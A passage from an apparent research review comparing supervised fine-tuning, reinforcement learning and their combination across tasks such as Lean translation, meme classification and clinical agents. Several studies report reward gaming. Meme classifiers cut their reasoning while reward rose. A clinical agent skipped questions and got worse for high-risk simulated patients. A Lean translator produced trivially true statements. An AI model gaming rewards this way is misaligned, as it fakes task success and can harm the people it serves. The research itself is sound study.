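The columns of $V$ are directions in the input, and the columns of $U$ are the corresponding directions in the output. The entries of $\Sigma$, the singular values, are how strongly the matrix amplifies each direction. For example, if a matrix amplifies one direction by 3 and another by 1, training can change those numbers, or it can keep them the same and rotate the directions, so that the matrix most strongly amplifies a different mixture of inputs.

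The singular values hardly changed during SFT or RL. Jin and colleagues replaced the final SFT model's singular values with those from the checkpoint in the same run where OOD accuracy peaked, and its accuracy barely changed. Restoring the directions instead changed accuracy much more. In Llama, restoring the leading 768 directions recovered some OOD performance, while restoring the leading 2,560 greatly reduced in-distribution accuracy. Qwen's OOD accuracy was less sensitive to these changes.

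This evidence is mainly correlational. The singular values are almost the same at both checkpoints, so restoring all the directions nearly recreates the earlier weights and should bring back the earlier behaviour. Restoring only some directions helps to locate the relevant changes but does not explain why they cause forgetting. In the layer that Jin and colleagues plotted, SFT alone and SFT followed by RL rotated the directions away from the base model in almost the same pattern, so the amount of rotation does not show whether training has damaged or repaired the model. They acknowledge that their analysis is not a complete causal theory.

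They also tried preventing the leading directions from rotating during SFT. This raised mean OOD accuracy across checkpoints 800 to 1,200 from 5.7% to 8.5%, with similar in-distribution accuracy, but the model still lost about half of its early OOD accuracy.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides stronger evidence that limiting rotation helps. In tests on two Qwen models and one Llama model, SFT with such a constraint followed by DAPO gave the best average scores on six OOD benchmarks. A competing SFT method often gained more during RL because it started lower, but RL closed only part of the gap. The constraint may help simply because it keeps the model closer to its base, so these results do not show that rotation has a special role.

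### Other tests of the starting point

Experiments on other tasks also show that the starting checkpoint matters, but not all of them show an upper limit. *WinDOM* (2026) trained models to find the right place to click on a computer screen. It compared 1,000 steps of GRPO started after 100 steps of SFT with 1,000 steps started after 900. On two OOD benchmarks, the early start reached a higher peak than any matched late-start checkpoint, though its in-distribution accuracy was three or four points lower.

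*SignalReasoner* (2026) reports a similar problem on wireless-signal mathematics, where RL starting from the final SFT checkpoint led to noticeably lower accuracy than RL starting from an intermediate one. The researchers suspect that the final checkpoint's answers had become too uniform for RL to explore alternatives.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used RL to teach a model to combine skills it had learned through SFT. The model generalised poorly when RL started after 1,000 SFT steps, much better after 2,000, and best after around 3,000. RL still worked well after 4,000 steps, when the model fitted the SFT data very closely. These results suggest that RL needs a minimum amount of SFT first, but they show no sharp upper limit within the range tested.

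Even the early peak does not always occur. Ren and colleagues found a dip followed by a recovery instead, and Yu and colleagues suggest in their survey that differences between the test tasks may explain the opposite patterns.

### Biology models that passed the peak

Results from biology suggest that RL can do more than restore what SFT has lost. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models that combine a language model with a network for reading biological data. In the DNA task, the model receives a normal sequence, a mutated sequence and a description of a molecular pathway, and names the disease the mutation contributes to. The OOD test uses unfamiliar pathways. In the RNA task, the model picks the best drug target from five genes for a given disease and cell type. The OOD test uses a disease absent from the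 training data.

They varied SFT from 1 to 32 epochs (passes through the data) and ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, from a strong SFT checkpoint. The table gives out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

| Task and model | Best SFT checkpoint | SFT, 32 epochs | Checkpoint where RL began | After 16 epochs of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, Qwen3-1.7B | 73.6% | 68.7% | 72.5% | 81.5% |
| DNA, Qwen3-4B | 75.5% | 71.0% | 75.5% | 83.8% |
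| RNA, Qwen3-1.7B | 56.8% | 54.1% | 54.7% | 68.9% |
| RNA, Qwen3-4B | 62.7% | 56.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

As in the card game, out-of-distribution accuracy peaked and then declined during SFT. But RL raised every model to 8 to 12 points above its best SFT score. The paper's abstract understates these results by calling them a partial recovery.

The RNA gains may come largely from better formatting. The grader could extract a final answer from only 79.1% of the smaller model's OOD responses before RL, but from all of them after one epoch. The model was right in about 69% of the readable responses before RL, and in 64% to 67% of all responses after two to eight epochs. RL may have mostly taught the model to finish its answers properly. But the unreadable responses may have been to harder questions, in which case RL also improved the reasoning. The paper does not give a similar breakdown for the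 DNA task.

Fesser and colleagues also split the RNA data by cell type instead of disease. OOD accuracy fell from 60.8% after one epoch of SFT to 39.2% after four. RL then raised it from 39.2% to 88.2% in one epoch and 95.1% in eight. In-distribution accuracy reached only 73.3%, so the unfamiliar cell types may have been easier once the model answered in the right form. The OOD test had only 102 examples, but a rise of this size is far beyond sampling noise.

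Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile. The smaller DNA model scores 81.5% after RL in one table and 89.3% in another, for what appears to be the same training recipe. In the protein task, the OOD gain during RL is roughly 0.08 according to the text, but in the table the larger model rises from 0.682 to 0.956. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

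In another experiment, they fixed the total at eight epochs and varied how many went to SFT and how many to RL.

| OOD accuracy | RL only | 1 SFT, 7 RL | 3 SFT, 5 RL | 6 SFT, 2 RL | SFT only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.8% | 74.6% | 78.1% | 70.1% | 71.3% |
| RNA, Qwen3-1.7B | 66.2% | 77.7% | 77.0% | 54.9% | 56.8% |

A short SFT stage followed by a longer RL stage worked best. The runs with six SFT epochs did poorly, but they also had only two epochs of RL, so starting RL too late may not be the cause. An RL epoch also takes more compute than an SFT epoch, so the runs did not all use the same amount of compute.

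A difference between the OOD tests may explain why RL passed the SFT peak in biology but not in the card game. The card game test uses the 11-12-13 rule, which contradicts the rule that RL rewards, so getting better at the training game can make a model worse at the test. In biology, a new pathway or disease changes the facts of the problem without reversing the instructions, so skills rewarded in training can still help.

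### Improving and restoring robustness

Whether RL improves robustness or only restores it depends on the model used for comparison. In the Open-R1 test, the 7B model's OOD average after RL was 3.5 points higher than after SFT but 0.6 points lower than the untuned model's, so RL recovered most of the robustness lost during SFT. In the DNA task, the smaller model scored 81.5% after RL, higher than both its 57.6% before fine-tuning and its 73.6% at the best SFT checkpoint.

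Restoring lost accuracy can still be useful in practice. Jin and colleagues compare RL to early stopping, which ends training before a model overfits its data. They found the best SFT checkpoint by testing on the altered rule, which a developer may not know in advance. RL can recover some of the lost accuracy without that knowledge, provided it starts inside the window. A developer with a sample of altered tasks could use it to stop SFT near the peak, which in the card game would work at least as well as RL with much less compute. In the DNA task, stopping SFT at its best checkpoint would still leave the smaller model about eight points behind.

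## Experiments that compare all three routes

The biology runs that split eight epochs between SFT and RL are unusual because every route had the same number of passes through the data. Most experiments compare a two-stage model with the SFT checkpoint it started from, so the two-stage model has had more training, and its advantage may come from that alone.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test starts pure SFT, pure RL and SFT-then-RL from the same base model and gives them equal data and compute, but matching one usually makes the other unequal. Suppose a project has 20,000 demonstrations for SFT and 16,000 further problems for RL. Matching the data means training the SFT-only model on demonstrations for all 36,000 problems and the RL-only model on the same problems. The compute would still differ, because GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt generates and trains on eight answers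 per problem, while SFT trains on one existing answer.

To measure robustness, the researchers also have to state how the OOD cases differ from the training data. Held-out cases from the same source test only whether the model has learned the task it was trained on. The researchers should choose checkpoints without looking at the test scores. They should also repeat each run, since a difference of two or three points between single runs may be due to chance.

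The comparison should also use strong versions of SFT alone and RL alone. In the Sokoban experiments, for example, a comparison with SFT on unvaried prompts would have led readers to attribute to RL an improvement that SFT could achieve with better demonstrations.

None of the following experiments meets all of these conditions, but several come close enough to be informative.

### Translating mathematics into Lean

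Lean 4 is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. In *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*, Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean statements, but not to prove them.

A statement that does not compile gets a reward of 0. If it compiles, a second model, Gemini Flash 3, compares it with a reference version and scores how well it preserves the meaning, from 0 to 1. This comparison is necessary because a trivial statement can compile. For example, one problem asks how many regions $n$ great circles make on a sphere, and a trained model translated it as the claim that $n^2-n+2$ equals itself. The statement compiled, but Gemini Flash 3 gave it 0.

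SFT used two passes through 20,000 pairs of problems and Lean statements. GRPO used one pass through about 16,000 problems, with eight rollouts for each. Su and colleagues varied how many of the GRPO problems had already appeared in SFT: none, 30% or all. They tested the models on 495 problems from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination, and 672 from the Putnam, a harder university competition.

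In the table, a translation is "faithful" if it compiles and the judge scores it at least 0.7. The "share" columns show the fraction of compiling translations that are faithful.

| Training | Gaokao: compiles | Faithful | Share | Putnam: compiles | Faithful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 10.2% | 51% | 11.3% | 3.3% | 29% |
| GRPO only | 50.9% | 28.1% | 55% | 36.1% | 11.9% | 33% |
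| SFT only | 61.8% | 41.0% | 66% | 28.5% | 14.3% | 50% |
| SFT, then GRPO on new problems | 77.6% | 51.4% | 66% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 49% |
| SFT, then GRPO with 30% repeated | 76.4% | 48.6% | 64% | 46.4% | 22.9% | 49% |
| SFT, then GRPO with all repeated | 62.9% | 40.6% | 65% | 29.1% | 14.7% | 51% |

SFT followed by GRPO on new problems beat either method alone on both tests. The advantage was smaller than in the dynamic-programming example, where the sequence gained more than the sum of the two methods' separate gains. On the Gaokao, SFT alone added 30.8 points and GRPO alone added 17.9, a sum of 48.7, while the sequence added 41.2. On the Putnam, the separate gains summed to 19.6 points, and the sequence added 20.3.

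Repeated attempts show how SFT made reward reachable. When the untuned model made eight attempts at each problem, at least one statement compiled for 40.2% of the Gaokao problems and 29.3% of the Putnam problems. The rest would give GRPO no useful groups. After SFT, the figures rose to 92.3% and 65.6%. This is a large change, though the training problems may have been easier or harder than these.

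The share columns are relevant to anchoring. GRPO greatly increased how often the model's statements compiled but hardly changed the fraction of those that were faithful. When GRPO started from the untuned model, that fraction rose only from 51% to 55% on the Gaokao and from 29% to 33% on the Putnam. When it started from the SFT checkpoint, the fraction stayed at about 66% on the Gaokao and 50% on the Putnam. On the Putnam, GRPO alone produced more statements that compiled than SFT alone, but fewer faithful translations.

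This resembles the calculation for two strategies with equal reward, except that a faithful translation earns more than an unfaithful one, so a long enough run should have raised the share. Su and colleagues note that the reward in the GRPO-only run had probably not finished rising. The share could also have stayed level because GRPO improved the model on easier problems while also making it compile harder ones, where faithful translation is less likely. The pattern is consistent with anchoring but does not prove it.

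The same model served as judge in training and testing, which could have favoured the GRPO runs if they had learned to produce outputs that it overrates. The level shares after SFT show no sign of this. Su and colleagues have not compared the judge's scores with those of human experts or a formal check of equivalence, so the absolute figures are less certain than the differences.

### Repeating the same problems in both stages

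When GRPO used only problems from the SFT data, the share of faithful translations barely changed, going from 41.0% to 40.6% on the Gaokao and from 14.3% to 14.7% on the Putnam. This run had the same number of problems and rollouts as the run on new problems, which gained 10.4 and 9.3 points. Extra training therefore does not explain those gains, which probably came from the new problems.

Su and colleagues did not test whether SFT would have matched the sequence if it had also trained on the reference Lean statements for the 16,000 new problems. These statements were available, since the judge used them for scoring. The experiment therefore shows that GRPO can make good use of new problems, but not that it uses them better than SFT would.

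Su and colleagues suggest that reward was already close to its maximum on the repeated problems. Because the model had learned their translations in SFT, its rollouts would earn similar scores and leave GRPO little to reinforce. In support, they report that the model's samples varied less when more problems overlapped. The training rewards fit this explanation poorly. Saturation should have been strongest with 100% overlap, so that run should have had the highest average reward, but the run with 30% overlap did. They also suggest, more simply, that new problems expose the model to a wider range of mathematics.

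The run with 30% overlap kept most of the benefit, gaining 7.6 points on the Gaokao and 8.6 on the Putnam. It trailed the run with no overlap by 2.8 and 0.7 points. Su and colleagues ran each condition once, so they have good evidence that complete overlap is wasteful but little evidence that moderate overlap does harm.

They go further and claim that GRPO helps only with new data, which does not hold for every task. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained their strongest text classifier with SFT on one-token answers and then RL on the same data, although they did not tune their RL baseline heavily.

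### Dividing a fixed set of hospital records

Hospitals in the United States assign each inpatient stay a diagnosis-related group (DRG) code, which affects how much they are paid. There are more than 700 codes, and the choice depends on the main diagnosis or procedure and on how serious any complications were. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to choose the code from a summary of the stay.

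"Out-of-distribution" has a different meaning in this title. It describes a task that is far from the model's general training data because hospital records are private. The 26,244 test cases came from the same collection of records as the training cases, so the test does not measure robustness to a changed task.

With GRPO alone, the untuned models quickly learned the required format but did not learn to produce correct codes. Format was not the obstacle here, although it seemed to be in the school-mathematics runs. SFT could supply the missing knowledge because its data included worked cases and the complete list of codes. The researchers produced the worked cases by giving the untuned model the correct code and asking it to explain the choice. An expert found that the explanations followed a sensible order but often contained factual errors.

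The researchers then divided 236,192 training cases between SFT and GRPO in different proportions. The table gives accuracy with a single attempt.

| Share of cases used for SFT | After SFT | After standard GRPO | After the best GRPO variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.6% | 52.8% | 53.7% |
| 75% | 46.5% | 53.5% | 54.7% |
| 90% | 10.5% | 54.1% | 54.8% |
| 95% | 47.0% | 53.5% | 54.4% |

No run used all the cases for SFT, but one used 95% of them, or about 224,000. SFT on those cases reached 47.0%, while an even split between SFT and standard GRPO reached 52.8%. The sequence was 5.8 points better with nearly the same data, but it also used much more compute.

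This SFT checkpoint scored 10.5% because it often did not present its answer in the correct format. GRPO raised its score to 54.1%, about the same as the other runs. The checkpoint had evidently learned as much about the codes as neighbouring checkpoints had, and RL made that knowledge usable.

RL otherwise seems to have made the model more consistent without teaching it many new codes. In the 95% run, GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy from 47.0% to 53.5%. Taking the most common of eight answers from the SFT model gave 53.3% without RL. GRPO also lowered the share of cases with a correct code among eight answers from 76.9% to 67.7%. These results fit Ni and colleagues' account of GRPO.

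The final scores are weak evidence for any particular split. They range only from 53.7% to 54.8%, and the researchers report the best result from each experiment, which favours settings with more attempts. The 95% run also had fewer than 250 steps of RL. The main practical reason to use a large SFT share is that it reached similar accuracy with less compute.

The best two-stage model beat DRG-LLaMA, an older supervised model, by only 0.9 points. DRG-LLaMA was trained on the same cases to select a code directly, without writing any reasoning, and reached 53.9%. Much of the gap between SFT and the two-stage sequence may therefore exist because the SFT model in that comparison was trained to imitate flawed explanations. Unlike DRG-LLaMA, the two-stage model explains each code. Four physicians who reviewed 30 cases gave its explanations a median of 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and accuracy.

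The experiment also offers a little evidence that when SFT has taught two methods, RL moves towards the one that gets more reward. Some demonstrations gave the reasoning before the code, and others gave the code first. During GRPO, the model often settled on giving the code first, so the explanation that followed could not have helped it choose the code. In a smaller set of runs, the researchers penalised this order to make the model reason first, and accuracy fell from 38.5% to 35.5%.

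### Hateful and propagandistic memes

*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) compares the three routes on two sets of internet memes. In the English set, the model decides whether each meme is hateful. In the Arabic set, it assigns each item to one of four classes: propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, or other. The base model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, reads both the image and the text.

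The simplest version of SFT trained the model on labels and written explanations. A fuller version added worked reasoning from GPT-4.1 and finer labels, such as the propaganda technique in use. The GRPO reward gave equal weight to a correct label and a valid format, and less to the explanation's length and its similarity to a reference. Some runs also rewarded sufficiently long reasoning.

The table gives accuracy and macro-F1. An F1 score is calculated for each class and falls if the model misses members of the class or wrongly assigns other examples to it. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

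| Training | English accuracy | English macro-F1 | Arabic accuracy | Arabic macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 70.2% | 0.69 | 63.1% | 0.28 |
| Simple SFT | 77.0% | 0.75 | 64.2% | 0.43 |
| Full SFT | 79.2% | 0.78 | 70.3% | 0.54 |
| GRPO only | 76.8% | 0.75 | 70.9% | 0.33 |
| Full SFT, then GRPO | 81.2% | 0.79 | 72.9% | 0.58 |
| Full SFT, then GRPO with reasoning-length reward | 82.0% | 0.80 | 72.6% | 0.60 |

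On the English memes, GRPO alone did as well as simple SFT, and SFT followed by GRPO did a few points better than either. The task has only two possible answers, so even an untuned model is often right and GRPO has plenty of correct answers to learn from.

In the Arabic results, GRPO alone had slightly higher accuracy than full SFT but a much lower macro-F1, probably because it neglected the small classes. Of the 1,134 test memes, 746 are not propaganda, and the classes "not a meme" and "other" together contain only 113. A model that always answered "not propaganda" would be right 66% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.20. A model that never predicted the two smallest classes could still reach 90% accuracy, but its macro-F1 could not exceed 0.50.

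The reward for a correct label did not depend on how rare the class was, so misclassifying a small class reduced the total reward only slightly. After SFT and GRPO with the reasoning-length reward, the model recognised about half of the memes in each of the two smallest classes. Two models with similar accuracy had thus learned to classify quite differently, depending on whether RL began after SFT.

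This is some of the better evidence for anchoring because it shows more than a higher score. But reachable reward may be part of the explanation if the untuned model almost never gave the rare answers and SFT made it start giving them.

The extra annotation in full SFT does not explain the whole difference. GRPO after simple SFT, which used the same kinds of labels and explanations as the GRPO reward, also reached a macro-F1 between 0.56 and 0.58 on the Arabic memes. (The paper's text and results table differ on which of two SFT versions produced which score.) However, the sequence had more training, with five epochs of SFT and five of GRPO, and almost all the results come from a single run.

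Kmainasi and colleagues also saw a reward shortcut. During GRPO, especially on the Arabic memes, the model's answers became shorter as it cut or omitted its reasoning, while its reward kept rising. SFT on worked reasoning reduced this but did not stop it, and adding a reward for longer reasoning stabilised training. Correcting the reward therefore helped more than improving the starting point, as the calculation predicts for a shortcut that earns more reward. The added reward raised macro-F1 by only one or two points and slightly lowered accuracy on the Arabic memes.

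As with the hospital codes, a direct classifier was a stronger supervised baseline than SFT on written answers. On the Arabic memes, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained only to choose the class reached 76.6% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.594, compared with 72.6% and 0.597 for SFT followed by GRPO with the reasoning-length reward. On the English memes, the classifier reached 78.0% and 0.77, and SFT followed by GRPO did better on both measures. SFT followed by RL therefore has a clearer benefit for models that must explain their answers than for models that only need to choose a label. Not all vision-language models benefit from SFT before RL, and some do worse with it.

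### Where SFT left RL little to improve

As in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, RL added almost nothing after SFT in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (Pandya, 2026). Pandya trained six models, with 250 million to 7 billion parameters, to answer questions in English and Hindi from numbered passages and cite the passages they used. The models went through three stages of SFT, then 500 steps of GRPO with groups of four rollouts. Pandya did not train any model with GRPO alone.

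GRPO changed the overall scores of all six models by less than 0.01. After SFT, five of the six already had a citation score of 0.98 out of 1 in English and almost no unsupported claims by the paper's automatic measure. If a model cites correctly 98% of the time, only about 8% of groups of four responses will contain a mistake for GRPO to learn from.

The sixth model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, failed in the opposite way. It cited nothing in its English answers after SFT, and its citation score was still 0 after GRPO. If its rollouts also contained no citations, GRPO had none to reinforce. The two cases correspond to the two extremes of the useful-group calculation.

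Saturation cannot explain everything, because some scores had room to improve. Mistral-7B had a Hindi citation score of only 0.52 after SFT, and factual consistency scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.40 across the six models, although the reward weighted this measure heavily. Neither measure improved much overall. The GRPO stage may have been too short or its settings too conservative, and Pandya leaves a wider search of those settings to future work. The result is therefore weak evidence that good SFT makes RL unnecessary.

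Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, describe a case where RL after good SFT improved average results but worsened results in the most important cases. They built simulated medical tasks in which the model MedGemma-4B asks about a patient's findings and then commits to an action. The reward is the value of the action for that patient minus 0.03 per question. Before RL, they trained the model on examples showing which questions to ask.

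SFT brought the model close to the intended procedure by teaching it to gather information carefully. RL then raised the average reward by cutting questions, and performance on high-risk patients fell. In the test set for medication refills, only 7 of the 60 patients were high-risk. If the model dropped three questions from every case, adding 0.09 to the reward each time, the average reward would rise even if the action for each high-risk patient lost as much as 0.77 in value.

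In another experiment, Murphy and Saenz removed many of the high-risk examples from the SFT data to see whether RL would teach the missing behaviour. It did not do so reliably, even though the model could still sometimes produce that behaviour. High-risk patients made up 14 of the 200 test cases. At that rate, the 300 training cases would include only about 20 high-risk patients, so RL would have few chances to reinforce the right response. Most of these experiments used a single training run, and their results depend on values the researchers chose for the simulator.

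### Equal budgets and altered tasks

The table sets out what each experiment compared and what it held equal.

| Experiment and measure | Pure SFT | Pure RL | SFT-then-RL | Were budgets equal? | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, faithful on the Gaokao (Su and colleagues) | 41.0% | 28.1% | 51.4% | No, the sequence had both stages' data and compute | None stated; separate examination problems |
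| Hospital codes, accuracy (*Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs*) | 47.0% on 95% of cases | Failed | 52.8% with an even split | Data nearly equal, compute not | None; same collection of records |
| English memes, macro-F1 (Kmainasi and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 | No, the sequence had five extra epochs | None; test split of the same dataset |
| Arabic memes, macro-F1 (Kmainasi and colleagues) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.60 | No, the sequence had five extra epochs | None; test split of the same dataset |
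| Citations, overall score for Gemma-2-2B (Pandya) | 0.903 | Not run | 0.903 | No, GRPO was an extra stage | None; test split of the same dataset |
| Clinical agents, reward (Murphy and Saenz) | Starting point for RL | Run in separate experiments | Higher average, worse for high-risk patients | No, RL was an extra stage | None; same simulator |

Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning scores best in all four rows that have results for all three routes. Only the hospital experiment comes close to using the same data for each route, and none of the experiments uses the same compute. The Lean experiment, with its run on repeated problems, comes closest to ruling out extra training as the reason the combination scores best.

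The advantage of SFT followed by RL extends beyond tasks with a narrow format and a few rules. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training* (2025) studies how a pipeline with both stages should use an expert's worked solutions to reach the highest final performance. On mathematics, it finds that SFT followed by RL has the highest performance ceiling.

None of the experiments in the table tests whether the model still performs well after a specified change to the task. They show that SFT followed by RL can produce a better model for the task it was trained on, which is only part of the inductive-bias argument. The Lean problems come from different exams than most of the training data, but Su and colleagues do not present them as an altered task or measure how they differ.

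Two of the three-way comparisons from earlier sections do include such a test, with different results. A short SFT stage followed by RL worked best in Fesser and colleagues' biology runs, whereas SFT alone produced almost all of the improvement in the marginal-value experiment.

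## When supervised training makes reinforcement learning worse

The three-way comparisons mostly favour SFT before RL, but in several other experiments the SFT stage made the final result worse. RL tends to keep the model near its starting point. This helps when SFT has moved the model towards a good method, but it also preserves the damage when SFT has taught a bad habit or removed useful alternatives.

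### Reasoning from rewards alone

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by RL without SFT. DeepSeek applied GRPO to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with a rule-based reward for giving a correct answer and for placing the reasoning between two markers. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% when the most common of 64 answers was used. During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its work without any demonstrations of this.

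The model could already get reward here without SFT. At a success rate of 15.6%, about 74% of groups of eight rollouts would contain both a success and a failure if every problem were equally hard.

But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and often mixed languages within one answer. A correct answer received the same reward in any language or mixture of languages, so the reward did not determine which the model used, as in the anchoring calculation. DeepSeek therefore began training the next model, R1, with a short SFT stage on a few thousand readable worked examples. It then used RL, a much larger round of SFT, and more RL. R1 reached 79.8% on AIME 2024.

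R1 also went through other training stages, so its advantage over R1-Zero does not measure the effect of the short SFT stage. A later version of the report, published in *Nature*, gives results for the intermediate models. After the short SFT stage alone, the model followed instructions better than R1-Zero but did worse on AIME, and later stages recovered the lost performance. The readable examples did not fully stop the model from mixing languages, so DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language.

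### Imitated reasoning in vision-language models

In *SFT or RL?*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) found a much larger drop in performance in models that read both images and text. They trained two versions of Qwen2-VL-7B using GRPO, with and without prior SFT on 25,000 worked examples, and averaged the scores on six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic. With SFT first, the instruction-tuned version scored 19.8 instead of 32.5 and the base version scored 25.7 instead of 30.7, an average loss of 8.9 percentage points.

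The instruction-tuned model had scored 28.8 before any of this training. GRPO alone raised its score by 3.7 points, while SFT followed by GRPO lowered it by nine points.

Chen and colleagues attribute the damage to "pseudo reasoning paths". The fine-tuned models copied the style of an expert's reasoning, including long passages of hesitation and phrases that signal self-correction, without reasoning any better. In a further test with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, SFT raised the reward at first but then seemed to limit how far RL could improve it. The run that began with SFT on 10,000 examples started GRPO with a reward of about 0.20 and ended at about 0.35, while the run with GRPO alone rose from about 0.05 to 0.5.

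The way the researchers made the demonstrations may explain much of this. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning from captions and other descriptions because it cannot process images. A model that imitates such reasoning may learn to rely less on the image. The researchers then kept the examples that two Qwen models predicted least well, on the theory that harder examples teach more. Even before RL, SFT on these examples lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average from 31.8 to 21.6, and SFT on the full set of 126,000 examples lowered it to 12.7.

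The GRPO runs were also short. Those without SFT lasted 49 steps, and if the runs after SFT were about as long, RL had little time to undo the damage. In the experiments with corrupted arithmetic, RL repaired much worse SFT checkpoints, but apparently in far longer runs. The results therefore support the claim that a short RL stage does not repair a model harmed by SFT, which is narrower than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that SFT is currently incompatible with GRPO for this kind of reasoning. In the vision-language experiments described earlier, where SFT did not damage the model, adding it before RL made little difference.

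### Entropy collapse

SFT can also limit RL without lowering the model's score, by making its samples too similar. The usual measure of variety is the entropy of the next-token distribution,

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.17.

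Suppose that these four tokens begin four different approaches to a problem, and only the fourth works. When the tokens are equally likely, 90% of groups of eight rollouts include the fourth approach at least once. After the distribution narrows, only 7.7% do. If the solution also requires a second choice with the same probabilities, narrowing reduces the share of groups that include a rollout with both correct choices from 40% to 0.08%. Entropy collapse therefore does the most harm on hard problems, where the successful answers are among those the model now rarely samples.

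In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They compared several ways of using written solutions to these problems, including SFT on complete solutions and SFT on examples that combined the opening of a written solution with a successful completion by the model.

In the researchers' own method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), the prompt contains the problem and the opening of the solution, and the model continues from there during RL. The model never imitates the solution. The researchers chose the shortest opening from which the model could succeed at least once, and mixed the prompts containing these openings in equal numbers with the original problems. The table gives results on the training problems and on AIME 2025.

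| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% |
| RL alone | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% |
| SFT on complete solutions | 2.00% | 12.37% | 33.89% |
| SFT on openings with the model's completions | 5.14% | 24.50% | 38.12% |
| POPE | 15.50% | 42.53% | 53.12% |

The SFT rows may show the models before RL, because the paper describes these methods as SFT followed by RL but then presents RL after SFT as a further test. In that test, RL starting from the second SFT model had a persistent entropy collapse, solved fewer hard problems than POPE, and achieved virtually no gain over RL alone. The safest reading is that SFT on these solutions did not help RL explore and reduced the model's general ability somewhat.

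Stopping SFT early did not solve the problem. Qu and colleagues report that the model memorised complete solutions after several passes through them, while after fewer passes it had high entropy and could not write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions. High entropy therefore does not guarantee useful exploration. In a separate experiment without SFT, they added an entropy bonus during RL, and the model's output became increasingly random, but it did not solve more problems.

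POPE's success suggests that demonstrations can help a model reach reward without being used as targets to imitate. The skills carried over to the original prompts, which gave the model no help. Qu and colleagues think this happens because the model often goes back over the opening it is given and so learns to reach similar points on its own. When they instructed it not to restate or revisit the opening, it solved more problems with help but had a lower pass@32 without help.

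### A better SFT score and a worse final model

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring SFT checkpoint is the best one to start RL from. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours, and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

Models that scored higher after SFT often did not score higher after RL. With Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, eight passes through the same demonstrations gave a better score after SFT than two passes, but a worse one after RL. Training on the shortest demonstrations also raised SFT scores quickly but led to weaker models after RL. For one set of Llama3-8B-Instruct models, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL.

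Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors. One is held-out loss, the SFT loss on demonstrations the model did not train on. As SFT repeats its data, held-out loss can start to rise while benchmark accuracy is still improving. The model then gives less and less probability to valid reasoning that differs from what it has memorised, and it gains less from RL.

The other predictor is pass@k for a large $k$. If a model gives $c$ correct answers in $n$ attempts at a problem, an unbiased estimate is

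$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The researchers used 256 attempts and $k=64$. Two correct answers in 256 give a pass@1 of 0.8% but a pass@64 of 44%, so pass@64 detects abilities that the model rarely shows. A checkpoint that always solves 40% of problems and never solves the rest has a pass@64 of 40% and gives GRPO nothing to reinforce. One that solves every problem 30% of the time has a lower pass@1 but a pass@64 of almost 100%.

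The table shows how well each measure ranked the SFT checkpoints by their results after RL. A rank correlation of 1 means the order was exactly right.

| Predictor | Llama, amount of SFT varied | Mistral, amount of SFT varied | Llama, choice of data varied | Mistral, choice of data varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT accuracy (pass@1) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | Not used | Not used |
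| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is unsuitable for comparing datasets, because a model can have a high loss just from a difference in style between the held-out demonstrations and the ones it learned. Each correlation uses only 10 to 17 SFT models, and the researchers report the best result from at least four RL runs for each model. Still, the improvement over SFT accuracy appears in every column.

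The study did not test the predictors on Qwen3-4B-Base, the model for which SFT was most often harmful. SFT raised that model's score substantially, but after RL, most of the SFT checkpoints scored lower than the base model trained with RL alone. However, SFT on the longest demonstrations improved the final result, and a mixture of 10,000 of the longest and 10,000 of the shortest produced the best Qwen3 model in the study.

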